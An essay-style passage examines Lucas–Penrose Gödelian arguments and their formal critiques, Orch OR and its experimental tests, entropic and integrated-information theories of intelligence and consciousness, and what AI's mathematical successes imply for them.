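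Chalmers got the idea for the proof from another reviewer of the book. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, explains the result with a thought experiment. A man has promised to answer questions truthfully by pressing a button marked "yes" or one marked "no", and the experimenter asks whether he will press "no". Either button gives a false answer, but he can press neither and keep the right answer to himself. The experimenter then replaces the buttons with probes in the man's brain that light a lamp marked "yes" or "no" as soon as he forms a belief, and asks whether the "no" lamp will light. If the man's beliefs are always true, it will not. But he cannot believe this without lighting it, so if he reasons from the assumption that he is never wrong, he will form a false belief, however hard he thinks.

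McCullough also objects that if Penrose's reasoning excluded computers, it would exclude every mathematical theory of the mind, including the kind Penrose hopes for. Penrose expects science to explain the mind one day with new physics that no computer can simulate. Suppose this physics gave us a formula picking out the statements that an ideal mathematician finds unassailable. Gödel's construction would work on that formula even if no computer could evaluate it. McCullough's example is standard set theory with every truth of arithmetic added as an axiom. No program can list those axioms, but the system still cannot prove its own consistency.

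### Penrose's reply and the trouble with it

Penrose thought it absurd that mathematicians could not trust their own methods, since a proof is meant to produce belief. He agreed that a reasoner who applies this trust to every possible statement will run into paradox, much as Frege did with sets. He therefore restricted the argument to what he called P-sentences, which state that a particular computation never halts. He imagined a being that asserts every true P-sentence and nothing else. The being may privately reflect that all its assertions are true. This causes no contradiction, because the sentence Chalmers constructs is not a P-sentence, so the being never has to assert or deny it. Penrose said he had restricted the robots in his book in the same way.

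This is a good answer to Chalmers's proof, because a reasoner can consistently trust its own assertions if they are all of one limited kind. But the second argument fails under that restriction.

Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs the argument line by line and finds that it depends on two principles. The first is that whatever people can prove is true, and the second is that anything proved in the course of the argument counts as something people can prove. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that no consistent theory with basic arithmetic can adopt both without restriction. Restricting them to sentences of arithmetic, which include all P-sentences, removes the contradiction but breaks the argument in two places. "I am F" is a claim about what mathematicians can prove, so it is not a sentence of arithmetic. F' proves a P-sentence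 whenever F proves "if I am F, then" that P-sentence, and the restricted principles do not cover this conditional. Trusting F about P-sentences therefore gives us no reason to trust F', but the third step requires us to trust F'. The fifth step also fails, because it requires F to prove a conditional that begins with "if I am F".

Penrose's robots may reason about anything, as long as the conclusions they certify are P-sentences. This restriction does not help his argument, because the argument also relies on the intermediate reasoning.

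Penrose wrote that his real reason for rejecting computational accounts of the mind was still the simple version of the argument that had persuaded him as a student, not the second argument. Some readers who agreed with him had said that the long arguments in *Shadows of the Mind* weakened his case, because a strong case would not need them.

### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a more careful, either-or conclusion from his theorems. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* sets it out using three collections of statements. T contains the true statements of mathematics, K contains everything an idealised human mathematician could ever prove, and F contains the theorems of some formal system. Everyone in the debate assumes that K contains only truths.

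Suppose some formal system F proves exactly the statements in K. Then F proves only truths, so it is consistent, and by the incompleteness theorem there is a true statement it cannot prove. That statement is not in K, so no human could ever prove it. Nor could anyone disprove it, because it is true. It would be absolutely undecidable, meaning that no human proof could ever settle it. So either no machine can match the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical truths that people can never prove, or both.

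Gödel called this a mathematically established fact and thought each alternative counted against materialism. If no machine can match the mind, he argued, the mind must be more than the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. That does not have to follow, and Penrose, who accepts the first alternative, concludes instead that the brain is not such a machine. Gödel also argued that if there are truths we can never know, mathematics cannot be our creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. This inference is also doubtful, since people invented chess and still cannot work out who wins with perfect play.

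The disjunction also depends on K being a definite collection. The idealised mathematician has no limits of time or memory, and in Koellner's treatment knows every truth of elementary logic, including some with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, sees no reason to think that "everything humans can prove" picks out anything definite. Penrose had claimed that an argument that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who fully grasps it. Avron answers that mathematicians from Euclid's time to Gauss's mostly rejected proofs that treat an infinite collection as a finished whole, though most mathematicians now accept such proofs. He also cites the dispute over Penrose's own argument. Avron is right that no theorem can establish that K is well defined. Gödel's reasoning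 shows what follows if K is well defined, which both Penrose and most of his critics assume for the sake of argument.

### Why neither half can be proved

In his first paper, Koellner uses a formal theory of truth and human provability in which Gödel's disjunction is a theorem. William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that, according to this theory, no one can know of a particular machine that it matches the human mind. But he also proved that the theory is consistent with the mind being a machine. In 2000, Timothy Carlson proved that the theory is even consistent with our knowing that we are machines, provided we don't know which. This is not paradoxical, since we can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose had a good argument that we cannot know which machine we are, and mistook it for an argument that we are not machines.

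This theory cannot express Penrose's second argument. Its truth predicate is "typed", meaning that it applies only to sentences that do not contain the word "true". This is the usual way to exclude the liar paradox, the sentence "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is not and not true if it is. But in Penrose's argument, the mathematician judges that F', which contains claims about what people can prove, is sound, and he must then count that judgment among the things people can prove. So truth and provability must both apply to sentences about truth and provability. Logicians call such notions type-free, and the paradoxes return unless they are restricted in another way. Gödel had hoped that a solution to these paradoxes would allow a proof that the mind is not a machine.

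Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests that hope in a system called DTK, which adds human provability to a type-free theory of truth by Feferman. As Corradini and Galvan (2024) explain in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, DTK separates determinate sentences, which are either true or false, from indeterminate ones such as the liar sentence. All sentences of arithmetic are determinate. Once we have derived a sentence, we may infer that it is true, or that people can prove it, only if we can also show that it is determinate.

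Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument is invalid there. Koellner finds errors in the third and fifth steps, where the mathematician treats "I am F" as true and then counts his conditional as something people can prove. Both inferences apply to indeterminate sentences. DTK does derive the sentence that no formal system matches the mind across DTK's whole language, but this sentence is also indeterminate, so deriving it does not show that it is true.

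Koellner then proved a more general result. If DTK is right about arithmetic, nobody can use it to prove or refute either half of the disjunction. This theorem covers every argument that uses only the principles of DTK, whereas most critics had found a mistake in one argument, leaving open that a better one might succeed. The theorem still holds when Koellner strengthens the principles about human provability, and he gives reasons to think that other plausible theories of truth would not settle either half. Stern did construct a consistent theory in which Penrose's strategy works, but considers the result unconvincing because it exploits a pathological feature of that theory.

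People who think that the mind is a machine cannot prove their view from these principles either. Someone might still discover a new principle about human provability that decides the matter, but both sides would have to be able to accept it without already agreeing on the answer. Nobody has proposed such a principle.

The philosophers Corradini and Galvan think Koellner was slightly too harsh. In *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, they argue that the two disputed steps become legitimate if "I am F" is only about arithmetic. The argument then shows that if a formal system matches people in arithmetic, people know at least one truth outside arithmetic that the system cannot derive. In DTK, any such truth involves the vocabulary of truth or provability. This is a real difference between K and F, but not the one Penrose wanted, because his claim was about computations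 that never halt. In a later paper, they add that a machine might even prove arithmetical statements that no human could, in which case we could never know that the machine was consistent.

### A proof of consistency inside arithmetic

Everyone in the debate assumes that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. In the survey *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that this assumption misreads Gödel, and that Peano Arithmetic can prove its own consistency in the sense Hilbert originally intended.

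Con(F) is a single sentence about all numbers. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. Peano Arithmetic proves every sentence in the series, but this takes infinitely many proofs. To combine them into one finite proof, Artemov uses a "selector", a program that takes any number n and writes out a proof that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. He adds a single proof, also in Peano Arithmetic, that the program always succeeds.

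The selector first measures the complexity of the formulas in the supposed proof of 0 = 1 that n codes. Peano Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, so the selector uses the definition for the level it needs. It then shows that the axioms in the supposed proof are true and that each step preserves truth, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1, which is false.

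This does not contradict Gödel. Artemov's proof shows that for every number n, Peano Arithmetic proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Getting from there to Con(F) would require the further assumption that whatever Peano Arithmetic proves is true, which it cannot prove about itself. Artemov argues that Con(F) is too strong, because the axioms of Peano Arithmetic also fit structures that add infinite "numbers" to the ordinary ones. In some of these structures, an infinite number behaves like the code of a proof of 0 = 1, although no real proof corresponds to it. Con(F) rules out such numbers too, while Artemov's series is only about the ordinary ones. For the ordinary numbers, Con(F) and the series are both true exactly when the system is consistent, but they differ in what it takes to prove them.

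A selector proof alone is not a reason to trust a system. Artemov describes a trivial selector that first checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If it doesn't, the selector writes out the check as a proof. If it does, the selector uses the contradiction to derive the required sentence. Peano Arithmetic can prove that this selector always succeeds, and could do so even if it were inconsistent. Artemov excludes such tricks by requiring a meaningful informal proof behind the formal one. This requirement is reasonable, but it means that the informal proof is what persuades us, and we accept that proof only if we already trust the axioms of arithmetic at every level of complexity.

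Artemov's claim that these findings dismantle the Lucas-Penrose argument is too strong. Lucas and Penrose relied on the Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to Con(F), and Artemov agrees that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove it. The method is also limited, since Peano Arithmetic cannot give a selector proof for the system formed by adding Con(F) to it. The findings do refute a popular version of the argument, which holds that a machine cannot check its own reasoning at all and that only a human can vouch for it.

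### What AI's proofs can test

Gödel's reasoning limits AI in one respect. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI that reads programs and either answers whether they will halt or abstains. They construct a program that asks the AI about itself, runs forever if the answer is "it halts", and otherwise stops at once. An AI that is never wrong cannot answer "it halts", so the program halts. People who trust the AI can prove this in a few lines, but the AI cannot give them the answer. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI can be perfectly accurate, trusted to be so, and able to solve every problem that people can. Unlike Penrose, they do not claim that people surpass every machine. The human advantage comes entirely from assuming that the AI is accurate, and a person would also be unable to answer correctly about a program that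 consulted that person in the same way.

Such a program exists only to defeat the AI it consults, so we can learn little from the theorem about how well AI can do the mathematics that interests mathematicians. Koellner's example of a system whose consistency nobody knew was Peano Arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added, and an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis even settled that case in November 2026.

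No proof of this kind can refute Penrose's logical argument, because he never denied that a machine can find whatever follows from stated axioms. His argument is about what any given system cannot prove, so it would have been no stronger if AI had failed at mathematics altogether.

AI's success is a much bigger problem for the claims about insight that Penrose added to the logic. He doubted that evolution could have produced an algorithm equal to human mathematical understanding, and he wrote in 1996 that it was extremely hard to see how anyone could build one deliberately. He also saw no good reason to look for one with "bottom-up" methods, in which a system learns instead of following a programmer's rules. AI systems that learned in this way have now solved famous open problems. Nobody has shown that they can prove everything people can, so they are not yet the algorithm that Penrose thought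 so improbable. But people used to cite proofs like the ones they found as products of insight. Either computation can produce insight, or some of the hardest problems in mathematics can be solved without it, and in that case it is less clear what Penrose's non-computational understanding contributes.

A defender of Penrose could reply that the systems' insight comes from the human proofs they were trained on. This is partly right, and where mathematicians guided the work, some of the ideas were theirs. But human students also learn from other people's proofs, and an open problem has no proof to copy. A better reply is that understanding shows in recognising that new axioms are true, rather than in finding proofs from accepted ones. Whether AI can do this is worth testing, but agreeing on a test would be hard because mathematicians themselves disagree about new axioms.

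Penrose answers that intelligence requires consciousness, so the machines have only "artificial cleverness". On that definition, no proof could show that a computer is intelligent, but the definition also changes his claim. Chalmers lists the positions that Penrose distinguished in *Shadows of the Mind*, including the view that a computer could imitate everything a conscious brain does without being conscious. Penrose rejected that view for a stronger one, that no computer could even properly imitate the brain's activity. Gödel's theorem was supposed to support the stronger view because it is about what a system can prove. It has no bearing on whether the system has any experience. If a machine equals mathematicians at mathematics and Penrose calls it merely clever, he is adopting the weaker view, at least for that ability, and that view needs a different argument.

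Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, which classifies objections to conscious machines. Anyone who argues that consciousness lies beyond computation in Penrose's sense must hold that it requires some problem-solving ability that digital systems lack, and each ability that AI acquires leaves fewer candidates for what that could be.

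## Theories of intelligence and consciousness drawn from physics

Since the 1990s, Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, have been looking for the brain process that Penrose says no computer can simulate. Their work is one of several attempts to explain the mind with a single physical quantity. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer derived intelligent-looking behaviour from a formula about entropy, and Tegmark proposed that consciousness is a state of matter. Tegmark built on the work of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose theory assigns every physical system a number that measures how conscious it is.

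### Gravity and the collapse of quantum states

A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there, but anyone who measures its position finds it in one place. According to the textbooks, measurement makes the superposition collapse at random. Penrose thinks that gravity causes the collapse, whether or not anybody is looking. A mass in two places would curve spacetime in two ways at once, which he considers unstable, and he estimates that the superposition lasts for about

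τ ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. More mass means a larger E_G and a faster collapse, so an electron can stay in a superposition almost indefinitely but a cat cannot. The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi independently arrived at the same formula.

In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) place this process in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. Microtubules are built from tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes. Hameroff and Penrose suppose that many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes together, that the cell "orchestrates" them, and that each collapse is a moment of consciousness. They call the theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

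The formula determines how many tubulins must take part. Hameroff and Penrose first set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second that accompanies consciousness. This requires an E_G of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. According to *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (McQueen, 2023), they calculated that about 20 billion tubulins in some 20,000 neurons would supply it.

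Orch OR has a bearing on AI only if, as Penrose supposes, the outcome of a gravitational collapse is neither random nor computable. An ordinary computer with enough time and memory can simulate any system that obeys standard quantum mechanics, apart from the random outcomes of measurements, and it can get random numbers from an attached device. Penrose's formula gives the time of the collapse, but nobody has written down a rule for its outcome. Even if experiments confirmed the formula exactly, they would not show that brains can do anything computers can't.

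### Whether a warm brain can hold a quantum state

An object stays in a superposition only if its surroundings carry no information about which state it is in. A single water molecule that bounces off the object carries away that information, which for practical purposes ends the superposition. Physicists call this decoherence, and it is why many quantum computers run near absolute zero.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how fast decoherence happens in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. Collisions would end this state in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For a microtubule, Tegmark considered a kink in its electric polarisation in two places at once. He ignored collisions, counted only the electrical effect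 of the nearest ion in the surrounding fluid, and got about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech and thought take between a hundredth of a second and a second, so the quantum state would vanish more than ten orders of magnitude too soon to play a part in them.

In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agree that neurons cannot be in a superposition of firing and not firing, but they object that Orch OR does not contain the kink that Tegmark modelled. In Orch OR, the atomic nuclei in each tubulin are displaced by about the width of a nucleus, seven orders of magnitude less than the 24 nanometres that Tegmark assumed. In Tegmark's formula, a superposition with a smaller displacement lasts proportionally longer. With this change and other corrections to the electrical part, they calculate that the superposition lasts 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also point out that his formula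 makes superpositions last longer in warmer surroundings, which is the opposite of what experiments show.

Hagan and colleagues are fair to correct the displacement, since a critic should test the theory its proponents hold. But 10⁻⁴ seconds is still 250 times too short for a collapse that takes 25 milliseconds. To close the gap, they suggest that ordered water and a gel of the protein actin shield the microtubules, which is a hypothesis rather than a measurement. The number of tubulins makes the problem worse, because if billions of them share one state, disturbing any of them can reveal the state of all the others.

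Later versions of Orch OR shorten the collapse time instead. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe one with ten million collapses a second, so a superposition has to last only 10⁻⁷ seconds. The shorter time requires more energy, and therefore about 10¹⁵ tubulins, one in ten thousand of those in the brain. Conscious perception takes hundreds of milliseconds. To account for this, Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubules vibrating at slightly different frequencies produce slower beats, as two mistuned strings do. They may be right, but a theory whose central timescale can be changed by a factor of 250,000 is hard to refute by measuring times.

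### Underground detectors and anaesthetised rats

A direct test of Penrose's formula would put something like a small mirror into a superposition and time the collapse, but physicists cannot yet isolate a mirror well enough. They have tested Diósi's version indirectly, because he added equations for how collapse happens. In his model, collapse constantly jostles every particle, which makes charged particles emit radiation.

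Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, under a mountain that blocks most cosmic rays. The expected amount depends steeply on R₀, the length over which the model spreads out each particle's mass. Penrose derives R₀ from the natural jitter of atomic nuclei, which gives about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres for the germanium in the detector. With that value, the detector should have recorded more than 140,000 extra events in 62 days, based on the figures in Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* It recorded 576 events in total, and the physicists expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. This meant R₀ had to be at least eleven times larger than Penrose's value, and the dark-matter detector XENONnT has since raised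 this lower limit by another factor of eight.

Curceanu and colleagues, who include several of the original experimenters, complain that people treat the experiment as refuting gravity-related collapse in general. It excluded Diósi's equations combined with Penrose's value for R₀. Penrose has no equations for the process, so his theory predicts no radiation. McQueen explains that Penrose thinks collapse works retroactively, so that the particle was always in roughly one place and nothing jerks it. If Orch OR instead adopted Diósi's equations with a larger R₀, a 25-millisecond collapse would require 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, millions of times more than a human brain has.

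Another kind of test came from anaesthesia, Hameroff's specialty. If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules, they should take longer to work after a dose of a drug that stabilises microtubules. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave such a drug to eight rats and timed how long they could still right themselves under the anaesthetic isoflurane. On average, the rats lasted 69 seconds longer than before the drug. The researchers timing the rats did not know which injections contained it.

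However, all the sessions with the drug came after those without it, and animals can develop tolerance to anaesthetics. Four other rats never received the drug, and their times also rose by 69 seconds between early and late sessions, though over a longer series. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. Ma and Wang report that another study broadly replicated the effect in mice with different drugs, so the effect may well be real.

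Even then, the experiment would show that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, not that quantum states do. Microtubules also carry materials around the cell and help neurons to change their connections. Wiest (2025), the senior author of the rat study, says in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* that Orch OR specifically predicted the finding. He is right, but any theory on which isoflurane acts partly through microtubules would predict the same delay.

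Measurements of light energy moving through microtubules come closer to the quantum claim. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports that energy migrated 6.6 nanometres in microtubules in solution and 5.6 to 5.8 nanometres once researchers added an anaesthetic. But even 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of one tubulin unit, which is 8 nanometres, and Orch OR needs a state that spans thousands of neurons. The review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no empirical support for long-lived quantum states in microtubules at body temperature. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes a better experiment to test whether clinical doses of anaesthetics reversibly weaken the microtubules' collective fluorescence, and whether larger doses weaken it more.

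### An equation for intelligence

Wissner-Gross and Freer published *Causal Entropic Forces* in Physical Review Letters in 2013, and Wissner-Gross later presented its formula in a TED talk as an equation for intelligence:

F = T∇S

In this formula, the entropy S measures the variety of paths a system could follow over some future period, whereas entropy usually measures how many microscopic arrangements the system could be in now. The gradient ∇S points in the direction in which that variety grows fastest, F is a force in that direction, and T sets the strength of the force. Suppose someone in a maze stands between a dead end, which offers one path, and a junction, which offers eight equally likely ones. The entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of paths, so it is zero at the dead end and higher at the junction, and the force pushes the person towards the junction.

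In the simulations, a cart that moved according to this force swung up a hanging pendulum and kept it balanced. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that this happened because an upright pendulum has the most possible futures. A disc that was too large to enter a tube used a second disc to get a third out of it, which Wissner-Gross and Freer compared to an animal's use of tools. Two discs also pulled together on a string to bring an object within reach. The results were striking because nobody had given any of these systems a goal.

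But nature contains no such force, and a real upright pendulum falls over when left alone. To compute F, a program has to simulate many possible futures and then push the system accordingly. The formula therefore describes a controller that already has an exact model of how everything in its environment moves. A baby or a robot has to learn this, and much of its intelligence lies in the learning. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) treats the principle more modestly, as an assumption about what an observer knows of a system's future, and uses it to model how groups of animals choose between options.

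Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found that the force is zero for a particle that receives a random kick at every moment, if the kicks are equally random everywhere. The entropy of the particle's path, S, is then the sum of the entropies of the kicks. This sum is the same wherever the particle starts, so ∇S is zero. Kappen allows that in continuous time a force can appear if the entropy is measured relative to a reference distribution, but *Causal Entropic Forces* does not specify one. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, was less critical and called the main claim "only partially true".

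The best-known criticism came from the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both at New York University, writing in the New Yorker. They said the paper solved only a few toy problems and gave no evidence that its method would work on harder ones, although a promotional video for software based on it had promised everything from walking upright to trading stocks. They also denied that intelligence means keeping options open, since an ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes when it can, and marrying limits people's options but isn't unintelligent.

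A defender could answer that eating the grapes keeps the ape alive and so preserves more futures than hesitating would. The formula might then work in this case, but almost any choice preserves some options and closes others, so its result would depend on how far ahead one looks and which futures one counts. In games, keeping options open is clearly a means to an end. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes an Othello program that learned to increase its own choice of moves and reduce its opponent's. That helps in the middle of the game, but the player with more discs at the end wins.

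This more limited claim is also the one that matters for AI. The 2013 simulations illustrate Omohundro's point that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources, but they don't show that intelligence is a force.

Other physical definitions of intelligence have a similar difficulty. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines it as the work, in a special causal sense, that a system does on its surroundings, divided by the amount of information the system irreversibly processes. This ratio applies to any machine or organism. To judge performance on a particular task, though, the paper adds a separate measure that counts only the effects that serve the goal, and someone still has to specify that goal.

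### Consciousness as a state of matter

Tegmark's *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014) starts by observing that liquids and gases can consist of the same molecules and differ only in how these are arranged and move. He suggests that consciousness might also depend on the arrangement, and calls conscious matter "perceptronium". It would have to store and process a lot of information, form a whole that couldn't be split into independent parts, and be fairly independent of its surroundings.

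The second requirement, integration, conflicts with the first. A row of independent switches stores the most information but has no unity. Integrating the switches means making each one constrain the others, which leaves fewer possible patterns. Tegmark calculated the effect for a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each memory is a stable pattern of activity. With 100 billion neurons, roughly as many as in a human brain, the network holds only about 37 bits of integrated information, because picking one item out of 100 billion takes about 37 yes-or-no answers. A single glance around a room seems to contain far more. When he generalised the calculation to quantum systems, the maximum fell to about a quarter of a bit.

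Tegmark called this a paradox and concluded that conscious matter needs some further property. That is reasonable in an exploratory paper, but the clearest number he derived differs greatly from what we experience, and he proposed no experiment that could show whether a piece of matter is perceptronium. He also wanted to explain why we perceive the quantum world as separate objects in space rather than divided up in some other way. Like his thesis of substrate independence, the proposal implies that silicon could be conscious if it processed information in the right way, though nobody knows what that way is.

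### Integrated information

Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, has been developing integrated information theory (IIT) since 2004. He starts from experience, which he says is always unified and specific, and asks what a physical system must be like to have it. He answers that its parts must affect one another so much that the whole does more than the parts could separately. The quantity Φ (phi) measures this difference.

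Two switches can illustrate an early version of the theory. Suppose each switch copies the other's last position at every tick of a clock. If we know where both are now, we know where both were one tick ago, which is two bits of information. But we can't learn anything about a switch's own past from its present position alone, so all the information belongs to the pair, and Φ is two bits. Now suppose each switch copies its own last position instead. The pair still carries two bits about its past, but each switch carries one of them by itself, so Φ is zero. For larger systems, we have to look for the division that loses the least information, because a system that can be divided anywhere with little loss is not unified.

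Finding that cut is the practical problem. The 302 neurons of the nematode *C. elegans* can be divided into two groups in about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways, and nobody can compute Φ for a human brain. The formula has also changed several times. In a 2016 paper, Tegmark catalogued hundreds of possible definitions, found that only a handful had the desired properties, and derived approximations that researchers could apply to laboratory data. The paper also showed that the idea of integration is compatible with more than one formula.

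IIT does account for some facts about the brain. The cerebellum contains about four fifths of our neurons, but people born without one are conscious. Tononi attributes this to the cerebellum's circuits working largely in parallel, with little exchange between them. Researchers who worked with him have also sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and recorded the electrical echo, which is complex when people are awake and simple when they are in deep sleep. Doctors can use this test on patients who cannot respond. But the complexity of an echo is not Φ, and other theories also predict more complex activity in a conscious brain.

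### Aaronson's counterexample

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, argued in a 2014 blog post that Φ can be enormous in systems that nobody would call conscious. He used error-correcting codes, which protect data on a disc or in a phone call by making each check digit depend on several scattered pieces of the message. Engineers can wire such a code so that every way of cutting it in two severs many connections. A large enough machine that did nothing but apply the code would then have a higher Φ than a human brain. He later pointed out that a large enough square grid of simple logic gates would too, since the grid's Φ grows without limit with its size.

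In his public reply to Aaronson, cited by Schwitzgebel (2025), Tononi agreed that a large grid would be conscious even if it did nothing interesting. He thought we should trust a well-founded theory over our intuitions about grids, and he noted that parts of the brain that seem to matter for our experience of space have a grid-like layout.

Theories sometimes overrule intuitions, but only after they have agreed with intuition about clear cases. People came to trust thermometers because they matched touch on boiling water and ice, and only then used them to settle cases where touch is unreliable. For consciousness, the clear cases are awake people, who are conscious, and stones and disc players, which presumably aren't. Aaronson's machine is in the same category as disc players. IIT would need a great deal of success elsewhere to outweigh this, and it cannot yet get that success directly because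 Φ is impossible to compute for a brain.

### A test against a rival theory

Researchers who favoured IIT and researchers who favoured global workspace theory tried to test the two theories against each other. Global workspace theory holds that we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. The researchers agreed on their predictions in advance, and laboratories with no stake in either theory collected the data. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and published the results in Nature in 2025.

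Supporters of IIT predicted that the back of the cortex would stay active and synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity at the front when the image appeared and another when it vanished. Each theory failed on a point that its supporters had considered important. Activity at the back of the cortex did track how long the image lasted, as IIT requires, but the researchers did not find lasting synchronisation there. They found information about the images at the front, but generally no burst when the images vanished.

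The neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT who trained as a physicist, had bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would identify the neural basis of consciousness by June 2023. Koch wrote in Scientific American that the contest was still unresolved by then, so he gave Chalmers the wine. That September, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. The word was too strong, because IIT's supporters had just risked a public failure. But the test measured where and when the brain is active, not Φ. IIT's supporters reached their predictions by adding assumptions about which brain regions have the most integrated wiring. Synchronisation at the back of the cortex, had it appeared, would have supported those assumptions more than the formula.

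### What follows for digital computers

In October 2026, Tononi returned to Nature with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block. In *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. They distinguish intelligence from consciousness, question whether the right computation is enough for a mind, and appeal to theories on which consciousness depends on what a system is made of.

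Seth and Tononi both give reasons to doubt that today's computers are conscious. In Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. On Tononi's theory, a conventional processor has a negligible Φ whatever program it runs, because each transistor affects only a few others at a time, so even a perfect simulation of a brain would feel nothing. His theory does allow a machine with brain-like physical connections to be conscious without being alive, which Seth would probably not accept. Campero and colleagues leave this possibility open by distinguishing the claim that computation alone does not produce consciousness from the claim that no digital machine can have it.

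The neuroscientist Steve Fleming, who had signed the letter against IIT, criticised the comment's first argument in *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026). He points out that its definition of intelligence covers anything a system does, so any ability an AI showed, however closely it resembled human awareness, would count as more intelligence and never as evidence of consciousness. He thinks this rules out conscious AI by argument when researchers should be investigating the possibility. He also asks why biology should matter to consciousness but not to abilities such as planning and imagination, and whether engineers could copy the relevant biology if someone identified it.

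Tononi could answer that his theory allows investigation, because anyone can inspect a chip's wiring. This is true, but we would learn about consciousness from the inspection only if IIT were right, and researchers have to establish that in brains first. Fleming's objection is therefore strongest against people who rely on the definition without accepting a theory like Tononi's.

AI's success in mathematics is a problem for Penrose, who ties consciousness to understanding, but not for IIT, under which a machine could prove any number of theorems without being conscious. Wissner-Gross's formula does not concern experience, and Tegmark's proposal leaves open whether a computer could be conscious. These scientists would answer that question differently, and physics alone cannot show who is right.

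AI researchers tend to side with Tegmark. In a 2024 survey of 582 researchers, cited in the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. These are opinions, and building AI gives the researchers no special evidence about whether it will be conscious.

### Simple laws and testable predictions

The search for a simple law of gravitation succeeded partly because astronomers could already measure the positions of the planets. The only available measure of consciousness is what people report, and chatbots trained on human writing can produce the same reports. Intelligence is easier to measure, through performance on tasks, though the result depends on which tasks are chosen.

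The search for a simple law has produced predictions, mostly when someone added details to the law. The formula for Φ became testable only with a map of which brain regions it favours, and the formula for collapse only with Diósi's account of how particles move. These additions also let a supporter blame a failed prediction on the details and keep the law. Penrose has legitimately kept his formula in this way, but an experiment like the one at Gran Sasso can't support him either until he supplies his own equations. Diósi had put his formula into a form that a detector could check, and he was one of the physicists who reported that the simplest version was wrong.

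## Physicists who dismissed large language models, 2023 to 2025

Penrose says computers can have only "artificial cleverness", however good they become. Other physicists who dismissed ChatGPT had more specific complaints, such as that it copied other people's writing or got simple questions wrong. These complaints are easier to check, but a few bad answers from 2023 chatbots cannot prove a limit on what any system trained on text could do.

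### Kaku on copying and truth

Kaku told CNN in August 2023 that a chatbot "takes snippets of what's on the web" and splices them together. According to Hetzner, he also said that chatbots have trouble telling truth from fiction, and he thought the excitement about them was distracting people from quantum computers. Both criticisms of chatbots had a basis, since chatbots learn from human writing, and training a network to predict the next word rewards it for repeating a common mistake as well as for stating a fact.

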